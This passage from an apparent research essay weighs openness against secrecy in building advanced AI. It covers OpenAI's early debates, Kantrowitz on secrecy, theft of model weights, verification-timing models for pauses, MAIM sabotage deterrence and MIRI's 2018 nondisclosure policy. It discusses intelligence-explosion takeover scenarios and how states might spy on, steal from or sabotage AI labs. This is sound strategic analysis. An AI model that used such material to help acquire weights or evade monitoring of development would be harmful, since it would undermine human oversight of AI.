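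The argument depends on two assumptions that Alexander stated, that takeoff is fast and that control is difficult. He agreed that OpenAI's approach made the most sense if progress is slow and AIs are easy to control, since the main problem would then be who owns them. He did not think the founders had shown that a monopoly would be bad enough to justify the risk, because governments could break up a company that grew too powerful. That reply is weak if a company gains power too quickly for governments to react, and he admitted that a fast but controllable takeoff would make Dr Evil a real concern. Even then, he did not think giving Dr Evil the research would be a sensible response.

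Bostrom questioned whether having many AIs would protect anyone. If developers all build on the same published code, their systems may share the same flaw and fail together. Competition between humans did little to protect the other hominid species that lived alongside them. He also pointed out that a single developer could balance several AIs against each other more reliably than a crowd of rivals would.

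The computer scientist Bill Hibbard defended openness against Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He wanted public opinion to turn overwhelmingly against large, secret AI projects. On takeoff speed, he pointed to how much computing power the first human-level AI would require. This is a reasonable reply to the image of Dr Amoral flipping a switch, since he would need a suitable machine as well as the plans, but it does not help against a wealthy company or a state.

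Some of OpenAI's founders were less committed to openness than their interviews suggested. On 2 January 2016, Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. The emails, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026), include a reply to Musk from Ilya Sutskever, another founder. Sutskever summarised the danger as an unscrupulous person with an overwhelming amount of hardware, and wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took "open" to mean that everybody should benefit from the finished AI and wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup".

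This was roughly the strategy of starting open and closing later, and it had the weakness Bostrom identified. Altman had told the public that anything the group developed would be available to everyone, but less than a month later his colleagues were privately planning for a time when it would not be. OpenAI published Sutskever's email in 2024, after Musk sued it, alleging that it had in effect become a closed subsidiary of Microsoft. Fortune (2024) reported the email as evidence that Musk had accepted the plan.

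Openness also helped OpenAI become a competitor. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher, complained in The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024) that Musk and OpenAI's leaders had abused DeepMind's willingness to open its laboratories to them. He was defending his old employer in a public quarrel, so his account is hardly neutral, but it describes how information can leak without espionage. The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* argued that OpenAI had made DeepMind more dangerous by becoming a credible competitor, and that sharing its results would help create others, some of them less interested in safety.

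Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, looked for a middle position. Like Bostrom, she separated technical information, such as papers, data and code, from strategic information, such as goals and forecasts. She thought papers and data were safer to share than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working system from a description. Researchers reproducing a neural network from a paper may struggle to find the right settings, or may have different computers. Releasing all the code for a very powerful AI would be extremely unsafe, but releasing none would frustrate researchers and prevent useful checks.

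Her compromise was to publish the objective function, which defines what the system is trying to achieve, and withhold the optimisation code that makes it good at achieving it. Outsiders could then check whether the objective represented society's values reasonably well, though a system that learns may behave in ways that nobody could predict from its stated objective. Her distinction between papers and code still helps in thinking about a lead. If a rival needs eight months to rebuild a system from a paper but two weeks to run released code, the leader has time for Bostrom's six months of control work only if it publishes the paper without the code.

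By 2018 OpenAI had adopted a position close to Bostrom's. It wrote in its Charter that it published most of its AI research but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this, while sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important. It also worried that the late stages of development might become a race without time for precautions. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

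The clause is meant to give a leader time even without a large lead, since the nearest rival would join it instead of overtaking it. It works only if OpenAI knows how far the other project has got and trusts its intentions, so it depends on the other project being open about capabilities and goals. Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) contrasted the Charter with Altman's *Our principles* (2026), which made no commitment about publishing research and did not repeat the promise to stop and assist. Altman did promise to put general AI into the hands of as many people as possible, which is close to what Sutskever had said "open" meant.

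### What secrecy costs

A project that stops publishing also loses something. The fullest statement of the case is "The Weapon of Openness" (1989), by Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineer and professor at Dartmouth College, who was writing about military technology in a long peacetime rivalry with the Soviet Union. He took his title from the physicist Niels Bohr. Teller (1987), in *Secrecy in Science*, recalled Bohr's advice that each side in the Cold War should use the weapon it handled best, which was secrecy for a dictatorship and openness for a democracy.

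Kantrowitz accepted that openness helps an opponent but argued that it helps the open society more, because science advances when people propose unexpected ideas and eliminate mistakes. Inventors often have to sell a new idea outside their own organisation before anyone inside will listen, and secrecy makes this much harder.

Kantrowitz divided mistakes into ordinary and cherished ones. People can correct an ordinary error without embarrassing anyone powerful, but a cherished error has defenders whose money, prestige or political position depends on it. Critics can attack a cherished error at meetings and in journals when the science is open, but in a secret project the side with more political strength usually wins. Kantrowitz thought secrecy did the most damage to projects attempting a large advance, because they have the most errors to find.

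Bostrom also argued that developers are more likely to deceive themselves about their system's safety than about its capability, because they can easily test capability but get less feedback on safety. Outsiders who can study the system may correct this. They may also care more about safety than the developer's own staff, since everybody benefits from it. An unusually careful group might lose by letting in less careful outsiders, but Bostrom warned that most groups will believe they are unusually careful whether or not they are.

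Kantrowitz also argued that secrecy corrupts an organisation, because officials learn to use it to hide waste, win budgets and defeat rival agencies. This habit takes time to spread, so a new organisation formed in an emergency, like those that American scientists set up at the start of the Second World War, can use secrecy well for a short time. By this argument, an AI laboratory that published freely for years and closed only for the last eighteen months before takeoff would have little reason to expect such corruption. It would have more reason to worry if it closed ten years too early.

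Kantrowitz's main example was the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a defence against nuclear missiles, which would fail if it could not tell an attacker's decoys from real warheads. Because the government kept research on such countermeasures secret, the public heard only rival authorities interpreting secret information in conflicting ways. Kantrowitz agreed that decoy designs should stay secret, but he proposed relatively cheap, unclassified academic research on countermeasures, separate from the secret programmes, so that the public and politicians could judge whether the defence would work.

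Kantrowitz supported the proposal with a case from cryptography. Admiral Bobby Inman, who had directed the National Security Agency (NSA), America's code-making and code-breaking agency, had objected to open research by a handful of mathematicians because it might show other countries that their codes were insecure. Kantrowitz concluded that even a small open programme could discover things those countries' secret agencies had missed, and he asked whether it might also discover things American agencies had missed. In his view, the open research made the United States stronger because it gave early warning of how an opponent might break American codes.

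Critics of Kantrowitz's claim that secret organisations decay have also used cryptography as evidence. The NSA probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, a way of attacking a code by studying how small changes in the message alter the result, years before it appeared in the open literature. Inman's objection also fits an agency that knew it was ahead and did not want others to catch up. The NSA was not a temporary wartime body of the kind Kantrowitz exempted, so its success counts against his claim. Critics have also pointed out that the atomic scientists' restraint about publishing may have given the Manhattan Project a decisive lead, and that private companies routinely develop products in secret without decaying. But academics needed only a few years to rediscover the British government's secret work on public-key cryptography, so a secret lead in such a field may be real but short.

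These examples don't settle how much harm secrecy does on average, because successful secret projects are easier to find than wasteful ones, which people have good reason to hide. Edward Teller, a physicist who worked on both the atomic and the hydrogen bomb, took an intermediate view. In *Dr. Edward Teller's Remarks on Secrecy*, prepared for a 1989 meeting at an American weapons laboratory, he wanted the government to protect precise technical details of military operations, but to keep fewer secrets overall so that it could realistically enforce the rules, and to limit how long secrets lasted.

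An AI laboratory that keeps its work secret may first notice the harm in recruitment. Researchers want to publish, and Sutskever had defended sharing everything in the short term because it attracted staff. Kantrowitz added that when scientists cannot publish, their rewards depend on pleasing their superiors, which discourages independent thinking. In the plan on Slate Star Codex, Dr Good wins because the best researchers join him, but they may prefer to work for Dr Amoral if he lets them publish.

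In Bostrom's idea model, a group of ten that needs three ideas has a 25 per cent chance of finding them in the period used above. If secrecy halves its staff, the chance falls to 6 per cent. The group is still about 70 times as likely to succeed as a lone outsider, but by protecting its ideas it has lost about three-quarters of its original chance.

### Whether a closed project stays closed

Bostrom compared open development with "perfectly closed" development, in which every developer has to make all the discoveries itself. This is a fair way to isolate the effect of openness. But he had written earlier in the paper that the movement of staff and interns is an important way for ideas to spread, and people can change jobs whether or not their employer publishes. He left this out of his long-term comparison, where the only involuntary loss he considered was seizure by a government.

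Alexander mentioned theft twice on Slate Star Codex, both times to reassure the reader. He wrote that the United States let the Russians steal its bomb designs and things turned out "pretty okay", and that Microsoft dominated computing with Windows even though every new version ended up on a website for pirated software. If secrets are this easy to steal, Dr Amoral may get Dr Good's plans without waiting for him to publish them. Alexander could reply that the Windows example doesn't apply, since pirates copy a product already on sale and Dr Good never releases his. But the bomb example would still apply, because those designs were stolen without ever being on sale.

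His picture of takeoff makes the problem worse, because the key ideas may be few enough for a departing employee to remember. He suggested that researchers might need only a few basic principles to reach roughly the intelligence of a cow, and could then reach human level and beyond by simulating more neurons.

The other contributors touched on theft and leaks but did not examine them closely. Altman worried that "Dr. Evil" might get hold of the one dominant AI, but he used this risk of theft to argue for having many AIs and did not ask how likely it was. Krakovna noted that complete openness and complete secrecy would both be difficult to enforce. OpenAI's Charter cited "security concerns" without explaining what they were. Kantrowitz came closest, writing that secret bureaucracies had often disastrously overestimated how safe their codes were, but he was arguing for open research and did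 not estimate how often secrets leak.

A closed project gives up recruits and outside scrutiny to protect its work from rivals. If that work leaks to a rival, the project loses much of the protection and gains few of the benefits of publication. Independent researchers still cannot inspect its systems, and the theft does not build trust between the competitors.

Secrecy that leaks can still be better than openness. A thief has no reason to publish what it stole, so the theft may add one strong contender instead of hundreds. In the idea model, publishing two of the three ideas makes it almost certain that at least one of a hundred lone researchers will succeed. If only one of them gets those two ideas and the others still have to find all three, the chance that any of them succeeds is about 17 per cent.

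This helps a leader mainly against many rivals. A single rival can make a six-month pause unsafe if it has the computing power to use what it steals and does not intend to wait. A state able to run a successful spy inside a leading laboratory probably has that computing power.

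## Spying on rivals as a source of stability

Stealing a rival's work shortens the rival's lead, but spying only to monitor its progress might make the race more stable. Suppose two states each fear that the other will secretly sprint, making an all-out effort to get through takeoff before anyone can react. If neither can see into the other's laboratories, both have a reason to sprint first. But if each expects to detect the other's sprint early enough to stop or match it, sprinting gains little, and neither needs to do it out of fear.

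This reasoning comes from arms control, and it is in tension with the finding of Armstrong and colleagues that information about rivals usually raises the risk of disaster. Teams in their model can only adjust their precautions, whereas real states can also threaten rivals, bargain with them or attack their machines.

### Shulman and Armstrong on verification

In 2009, Shulman addressed a dispute about whether governments could slow AI development to make time for safety. Some authors had called for regulation to slow development, while others replied that competition between jurisdictions would defeat it, sometimes citing failed attempts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman discussed how intelligent software differs from nuclear weapons and stressed that an intelligence explosion might leave people too little time to deliberate or supervise.

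The Center on Long-Term Risk's *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* cites his paper for the point that private developers will find it harder to operate in secret as government surveillance improves. That does not imply that two states would be safer if they spied on each other.

In 2011, Shulman and Armstrong thought governments had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons. They reasoned that states could tolerate one more nuclear power, because deterrence has been stable and nuclear states protect their allies, but that an AI capable of starting an intelligence explosion would expose every state at once to an accident or to domination by whoever built it.

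They also thought such an agreement would be harder to verify. Nuclear weapons require rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment, which inspectors can look for, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Verification would therefore take "incredibly intrusive monitoring of scientific personnel and computers" in every participating country. Violations would also be harder to punish. Other states can impose sanctions on a country that breaks a nuclear treaty, but a country that goes through an intelligence explosion in secret might become strong enough to ignore them.

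Shulman and Armstrong did not argue that spying would steady a race. They mentioned espionage only as theft, in the case of the Soviet bomb, and treated intrusive monitoring as an obstacle to agreement. They did not discuss attacks on a rival's AI project either, though they came close when they suggested that a state that had already won might disarm its nuclear-armed rivals and keep its monopoly at far lower cost than the United States could have kept its nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949. A rival that believed this would have a reason to strike before the leader finished, but Shulman and Armstrong concluded only that states that distrusted their rivals with such power would push their own research forward and bring it under government control.

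### Detection and response against the length of a sprint

In their account, a secret sprint is dangerous because it may be over before anyone can punish it. This suggests a simple timing condition, which does not appear in their text and is new here, as are the figures that illustrate it. Watching can deter a secret sprint only if

detection time + response time < the time the sprint needs.

If a rival takes three months to detect a sprint and six more to respond, it will have responded by month nine. That is three months before a twelve-month sprint ends, but three months too late for a six-month sprint.

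| Length of sprint | Time to detect | Time to respond | Response complete | Can watching deter it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3 months | 6 months | Month 9 | Yes |
| 6 months | 3 months | 6 months | Month 9 | No |
| 6 months | None | 6 months | Month 6 | No |
| 6 months | 3 months | 2 months | Month 5 | Yes |

Better spying alone would not let the rival respond in time to the six-month sprint. Even if the rival learned of the sprint on its first day, a six-month response would be complete only as the sprint ended, so the rival would have to prepare a quicker response in advance. With the twelve-month sprint, the rival could take almost six months to find out and still respond in time.

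How long a response takes depends on its kind. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report on how AI developers can make claims that others can check, points out that no outside authority enforces arms control agreements. States have to act themselves, through sanctions, weapons programmes of their own or military force. Sanctions may take years to hurt. A rival's own sprint takes about as long as the sprint it answers, unless the rival was already ahead. A prepared cyberattack might take days. Detection also requires more than a spy's first report. Analysts have to believe the report and then convince political leaders who may never have taken the danger seriously.

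American arms controllers used a similar standard long before. *AI Verification* (2021), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, quotes Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense, who wanted the United States to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". His standard allows undetected violations that are too small to change the military balance. Such violations would be harder to accept under an AI treaty if a small secret project might set off an intelligence explosion.

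Theft makes the condition harder to meet because it shortens the thief's own sprint. Suppose a follower needs twelve months to complete a sprint with its own techniques, but only eight with the leader's stolen weights. A leader that needs nine months to detect and respond could stop the twelve-month sprint but not the eight-month one. Spying on a rival's laboratory may therefore both deter the rival from sprinting and make the spying government's own sprint harder to stop.

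### Why the time to respond may shrink

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), by the economist Li Gan, considers a negotiated pause in which a leader and a follower six months behind both stop improving their systems. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs twelve months to catch up, twice its original lag, because 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from diffusion out of the leading project, which diminishes as the gap closes.

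Both countries keep installing computers during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months, so a follower that cheats later has more machines to cheat with. Gan defines the response window as the time the follower needs to catch up, minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme. The table shows how catch-up time falls in his calibration. The last column, which is not his, compares catch-up time with three months to detect cheating and six to respond.

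| Months into the pause when the follower cheats | Months it needs to catch up | Margin after nine months of detection and response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 3.00 months to spare |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.25 months to spare |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.39 months too late |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.90 months too late |
| 24 | 5.74 | 3.26 months too late |

The margin disappears about ten and a half months into the pause, although the gap between the two systems has not changed. A government that judged its safety only by comparing the rival's best model with its own would see no reason for concern.

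Gan also allows for uncertain detection. A country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both sides keep to the agreement and 3.2 if it cheats and its rival does not respond. If its rival catches it in time and restarts, the two race, and the payoff is 1. If *p* is the probability of getting caught in time, cheating is worth *p* + 3.2(1 − *p*), which equals 2.5 when *p* is about 0.32, so a chance of roughly one in three is enough to make cheating unattractive. This safety is fragile, because at that probability a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

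At the start of the pause, monitoring would reach that probability if it took an average of 31 months to expose a cheat. By month 24, the average would have to be 15 months. In Gan's example, neither country would pay for monitoring that exposed cheating in less than about 18 months on average, so the agreement is no longer worth its cost after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the beginning. These dates assume that the leader can restart at once. If it needed six months, as in the earlier illustration, the same formula would require a catch-up time of almost thirteen months, and no agreement would work even on the first day.

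Gan acknowledges that he made up the payoffs and costs, so the dates are not a forecast. He also assumes that a country loses something important as soon as its rival passes it. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts as planned and still reaches the most advanced level first. The follower would therefore gain nothing by cheating if only finishing first mattered.

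The result depends heavily on how similar the two countries are. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, less than half the nine months that detection and response would take. Gan also found that cutting off diffusion to the follower lengthens its catch-up time, so in his model a leader that protects its techniques has more time to discover that the other side is cheating. The leader therefore benefits from seeing into its rival while preventing the rival from seeing into it, an arrangement that neither side can expect the other to accept.

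### Governments as watchers

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether governments would notice an intelligence explosion coming (pp. 84–85). He thought that intelligence agencies were not looking very hard for promising AI projects, presumably because few people believed that superintelligence was close. *Nick Bostrom's curiously exaggerated expectations of government regulation of AI* (Carrigan, 2023) quotes his prediction that the major agencies would probably start to monitor the relevant groups and individuals if prestigious scientists came to believe it was close. A powerful state might also take control of a leading project. One member of KatjaGrace's reading group wrote that he had not given this possibility enough thought before, and noted Bostrom's warning that the agencies' apparent lack of interest might be a pretence.

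Bostrom thought a very large project would be easy to monitor, but a small one designed to be secret from the start might be hard to trace (p. 85). Authorities could also overlook a project that operated openly, for instance if firms and academics fought politically against the idea that their research was dangerous.

Larks, another member of the group, gloomily concluded from this that a government worried about small teams has more reason to outrun them with its own project than to ban everyone's work, and that other states will see that project as a competitor. Larks reasoned that successful projects usually have large budgets, hire well-known experts and send people to conferences, so a government can find and nationalise them. But it can't be sure of finding every basement project, so a ban would be hard to enforce.

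Small projects also take longer, which gives governments more time to find them. But if published work has left only one idea to discover, a government would be looking for a project that is hard to find and quick to complete.

States could try to avoid the problem by building one system together. Bostrom discussed the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put nuclear technology under an international body. The Soviet Union refused it because the communist states would have been outvoted at the United Nations, according to a reader in KatjaGrace's group. Bostrom also considered that a country might defect from a global collaboration, and Larks made his remark about thumb drives in discussing that possibility.

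A partner who secretly left a joint project with a copy of its system would start level with the others. If they were holding back for the sake of safety, the defector's lead would be the time they took to notice and resume developing their own copies. That lead would be four months if they took three months to notice and one to resume. In a one-year takeoff with the proportions of Bostrom's example, a lead of just over three months is enough to finish before a rival's growth begins to speed up. The joint project could therefore fail within a few months of the theft.

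### Information that also arms the observer

Monitoring a rival closely enough to be reassured can also reveal how to defeat it. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman call this the transparency-security trade-off and use it to explain why arms control is rare. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, a 2021 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, examines how new technology might change the trade-off. A treaty that bans a weapon from military bases, for example, can be checked only if each side reveals where its bases are, which also gives the other side a list of targets. American and Soviet inspection teams routinely included intelligence staff, and both governments quietly accepted this.

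The article identifies several factors that ease or worsen the trade-off. If a state already collects the observations it needs from outside, for instance by satellite, using them to check a treaty adds no new danger. When checking requires access, a state will accept inspection more readily if it can control what the inspector learns and prove that the control works. A fixed camera has a known resolution and field of view, but a human inspector can look around, and nobody can show what the inspector remembers even if the host confiscates the notes.

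A state that gets better at hiding violations makes its rivals demand more intrusive inspections, but it can allow inspections more safely if it gets better at protecting its other secrets. Researchers on nuclear verification have tried to provide that protection with "information barriers", devices that confirm a fact about a warhead without revealing its design.

The article does not consider treaties that limit AI development, but its reasoning raises a problem for them. An inspector who reads a laboratory's training code to check that it isn't preparing a forbidden system may learn an algorithmic insight, and searching the inspector on the way out would not prevent it from leaving. Counting chips or measuring electricity use reveals much less. But a rival that found a much more efficient training method could carry out a sprint with fewer chips, so the number of chips would gradually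 become a poorer guide to what they could do. Shulman and Armstrong had assumed that inspectors would have to monitor both scientists and computers.

Spying from outside has the same problem. A satellite photograph of a missile silo doesn't give the photographer a missile, but an intruder in an AI company's network, who may be the best source on its progress, might also be able to take its weights. Breaking in may be the easiest way both to observe an AI rival closely and to steal from it.

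A state that learns something by spying may also be slow to use it. If it accuses a rival publicly, the rival may work out how it knew and close off the source. The article cites research by Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson showing that states hesitate to reveal treaty violations for this reason. Commercial satellite images help, since a government can show them to allies without exposing its own methods, but they are unlikely to show what is running inside a building. A government that discovers a sprint through a well-placed informant may therefore spend weeks or months deciding whether using the evidence is worth losing the informant. This delay should be counted in the response time.

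AI might change the balance as a monitoring tool because it can process far more information than human analysts can. However, states keep their algorithms secret and are uncertain what those algorithms might infer from the data, so a state that let an AI system inspect it could not know what it had given away. The 2021 article concluded that AI would make agreements less likely overall.

Some recent proposals rely on intelligence services anyway. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft plan for a coalition of states, would restrict both research and development and check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews with researchers and whistleblower programmes. It lists a secret state-backed project inside the coalition as one way the plan could fail. Leaders might then have to either risk that project succeeding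 or take the risk of abandoning the agreement to build superintelligence themselves.

An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security, questions whether arms control is the right precedent. Some nuclear agreements depended on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. A race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. Each state would then learn from monitoring how close the other was to winning, but neither would gain a reason to stop.

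### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a reason to stop racing that does not require a treaty. A great power that saw a rival close to superintelligence would fear for its survival and sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks on data centres and then, if it chose to go further, with physical attacks on computers and power supplies. Because every power could expect this, none would try to race ahead alone. They called the situation mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They argued that it already exists and that governments should make it more stable.

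The proposal replaces a slow response with a quick one. Suppose again that detection takes three months and that a cyberattack then takes two. The attack would hit in month five of a six-month sprint. If it delays the project by six months, the sprint takes twelve, leaving time for slower responses that would otherwise come too late. A state could hold the project back by repeatedly damaging it faster than its owner could repair it, without destroying it permanently.

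In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), Delaney collected the arguments for and against the proposal, including criticisms from people at RAND, MIRI and his own Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. For the case in which the United States leads and China considers sabotage, he split the argument into claims that each depend on the one before.

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
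|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American development by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | About 60% |
| All of these happen | About 25% |

The estimates are personal judgements, but they show where people disagree. China may doubt that any advantage could overcome its nuclear weapons, and even an early superintelligence might struggle to disable every warhead. China may also fear that missile strikes on American soil would start a war. It might not know when to act, because a project can grow in small steps without crossing an obvious line. Defenders of the proposal reply that vague threats can also deter, and that a state can start with minor sabotage and make its limits clear by escalating gradually.

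Delaney thought American companies would probably lack the security to stop China from tracking their technical progress, which agrees with what Kokotajlo had heard from security experts. But Delaney also noted that many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. China's government could therefore follow American progress and still misjudge what it means. He added that predicting the effects of a new technology is much harder than using spies to follow its development.

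Takeoff speed matters here as it did in Bostrom's argument. China may find out too late if takeoff is very fast, while a slow takeoff may produce no decisive advantage to prevent. Delaney thought that a takeoff lasting between months and years would probably give China time to notice and respond. The simple timing condition is most sensitive in this range, since nine months of detection and response would be fast enough for one of Bostrom's moderate takeoffs but too slow for another.

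Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal works only if projects are hard to hide, while Shulman and Armstrong worried that a project could finish in secret. Part of the difference comes from what AI now requires. In 2011 it was natural to stress that researchers needed no rare materials. By the 2025 proposal, the most capable systems depended on very large concentrations of computers, which Delaney described as relatively easy to sabotage. But a government that expected attacks could move its computers underground or spread training across many sites. Delaney expected this to take time and money, and perhaps give China a chance to catch up, but it would also make the government's project harder to detect. Shulman and Armstrong's worry would then return, even though projects had grown much larger.

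Poor security could also keep the peace by making the lead too small to fear. A follower that can keep stealing the leader's weights deep into an intelligence explosion may never fall far enough behind to need sabotage, which Delaney listed as a reason to doubt that China would attack. A follower with much less computing power, however, might be unable to keep up even with the same models. The peace would also last only as long as the thefts did, and the follower might not know beforehand when the leader was about to stop them.

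This gives people who favour MAIM a reason to oppose strong security. Delaney suggested that they might not want American projects to reach security level five, the top of a common five-point scale, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Weaker security would let rivals see into the projects and make their cyberattacks more effective, so rivals would have less need for missiles. Supporters of MAIM might also want data centres built far from cities and military bases, to limit casualties in an attack. People who would rather see the United States race ahead would instead want hardened sites, distributed training and a credible threat of severe retaliation.

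A laboratory could try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by disclosing its progress while locking up its weights. Rivals could follow the capabilities of its models and the size of its training runs without being able to copy the models. They would detect advances sooner, but they would still have no quick response short of physical force. To sabotage a training run without a physical attack, a state needs access to the laboratory's computers, and much the same access might let it steal the finished model.

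## MIRI's 2018 decision to keep research private

In 2018 MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, had a small staff and no powerful AI system, but it decided to keep most of its ideas private. In November its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that results would stay internal "unless there is an explicit decision to release those results", a policy MIRI called "nondisclosed-by-default". Researchers had previously needed a reason to withhold a finding, but would now need a reason to publish one, usually a specific benefit to safety.

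### What MIRI was working on

MIRI adopted the policy alongside a research programme it had begun in 2017, based on ideas from Soares, Yudkowsky and their colleague Benya Fallenstein. Developers usually train AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a network's numbers in many small steps to reduce its errors. The method works even if nobody understands the resulting system, and Soares feared that it could produce powerful systems pursuing goals nobody had intended. MIRI wanted new foundations for powerful AI that would let people see how a system worked and direct it at a chosen task. It also planned to build software for testing control problems that earlier experiments had left out.

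Soares called the purpose of the research "deconfusion", meaning learning to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. For example, the best mathematicians of 1700 were confused about infinity, but students today can avoid that confusion because later mathematicians developed better concepts and passed them on. Soares did not expect the research to produce useful products soon, and guessed that most outsiders would think it had no practical interest.

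MIRI also continued an older programme, Agent Foundations, on the mathematics of how a reasoner should think and decide when it is part of the world it reasons about. Much of this work stayed public. In 2018 MIRI published "Embedded Agency", a long introduction to the subject, and many shorter results. But MIRI gave no technical details of the newer programme.

### The reasons

Soares's best-known reason was that insights into safe AI might also help people build dangerous AI. He contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer works with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number, so that rounding errors cannot go unnoticed. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and if MIRI's insights were like that, MIRI should spread them widely. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering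 the machine learning methods that can. An insight of that kind might help a careless developer years later.

Soares thought it was very hard to know in advance which kind an insight would be, so he favoured "potentially very long" delays. He conceded that the danger was smaller if existing methods were already close to producing general AI, because MIRI's theories would then arrive too late to influence how others built it. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close general AI was, and he did not want a policy that was safe only if it was near.

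Soares reported that the fear of helping the wrong people was also slowing the research. He and others flinched from ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and so avoided a wide area that might include most of the deep insights they were looking for. Researchers said they thought more freely at MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would get out without a tedious approval process, because they could have an idea first and worry later about whether to release it. Soares relied on the researchers' own impressions and did not compare what they produced in closed and open settings.

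Soares also wanted to save time. He thought MIRI's work was still at the stage of Michael Faraday's notes, hundreds of pages on electricity that James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. People who had read MIRI's papers often misunderstood why it had written them, so he doubted that they would miss much if new work stayed private.

When MIRI wanted to release something, it could tell the public, other closed safety groups, or only groups with a strong commitment to security and the common good. Soares expected later staff to make better choices than he could, but acknowledged that waiting gives others less time to build on a result and makes them more likely to duplicate the work.

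### What had to be true

MIRI openly said it expected the policy to make recruiting and fundraising harder, reduce feedback from outsiders, and limit the benefits to other safety researchers. Soares promised to offset some of the damage to recruitment and was not very worried about the loss to other researchers, but he expected the remaining drawbacks to take full effect. He still expected the policy to speed up the research significantly on net.

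The secrecy could protect people only if the programme produced important insights and at least some of them were useful to people building dangerous systems. The freedom to think without holding back required only that the researchers trusted each other to keep quiet. The policy could therefore be worthwhile for MIRI's productivity even if no outsider would ever have misused the results.

For secrecy to preserve a lead, others also had to be slow to find the same insights. MIRI had some reason for optimism, because it was deliberately avoiding the methods most of the field was working on. But Britain's secret work on public-key cryptography had stayed ahead of academic researchers for only a few years.

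The staff also had to keep the secrets. Suppose that each person who knows one has a 1 per cent chance of letting it out in any year. The chance of at least one leak within three years is then 45 per cent for a group of twenty and 95 per cent for a group of a hundred. The 1 per cent rate is invented, but the example shows why a small organisation could hope to keep secrets that a large laboratory would probably leak. But MIRI planned to grow, aiming to add ten research staff by the end of 2019. In 2018 it also hosted nine research interns for about two and a half months each, though there is no reason to think that all of them learned its secrets.

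Some of the people who knew the secrets had jobs that largely involved talking to outsiders. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, Shlegeris said his technical work was mostly on undisclosed research. He also ran most of the technical interviews for engineers and had toured the East Coast meeting groups of people interested in MIRI's concerns. He warned that there were many questions he could not answer. MIRI depended on his discretion and that of anyone else who both knew the work and recruited for it.

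Finally, MIRI had to be able to do without outside criticism. Soares seems to have found this condition the easiest to accept, because he thought few outsiders understood the problems well enough to help.

The policy was aimed at publication and careless talk. Soares did not mention intruders or spies, or discuss what would happen when employees left with knowledge of MIRI's ideas. An organisation may have good reasons not to describe its security measures in a blog post, so his silence does not show that MIRI neglected them. But his argument did not depend on the quality of MIRI's computer security.

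### Yudkowsky's standard for a secure project

Yudkowsky had thought about intruders a year earlier, in November 2017, when he answered an AI researcher who had asked what a good project to build general AI would look like. MIRI released his answer only in 2022, as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022). His six requirements were a trustworthy command, "closure", operational security, a commitment to the common good, a deep understanding of how hard safety is, and enough resources to stay ahead.

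Closure is the ability to keep results from getting out by default, and operational security, or "opsec", is protection against theft. He graded each requirement, and a project had to reach the level "adequate".

| Level | Closure | Operational security |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Staff may withhold work, at some personal cost | Random people cannot wander through the building |
| Improving | A closed group inside the project keeps its own secrets, with the leaders' approval | Encryption and confidentiality agreements; "your little brother" cannot steal the work |
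| Adequate | Everyone agrees with secrecy, and people learn only what they need to know | Major governments cannot steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort; staff pass screening like that for a security clearance; the code runs on computers cut off from outside networks, with guards in the room |
| Excellent | No level given | Military or national-security grade |

The 2018 announcement described something between the improving and adequate levels of closure, but it contained no information that could be used to grade MIRI's opsec. It also concerned an earlier stage than Yudkowsky's document. Soares wanted to protect ideas whose importance was uncertain, while Yudkowsky was describing a project that had, or would soon have, a working general AI.

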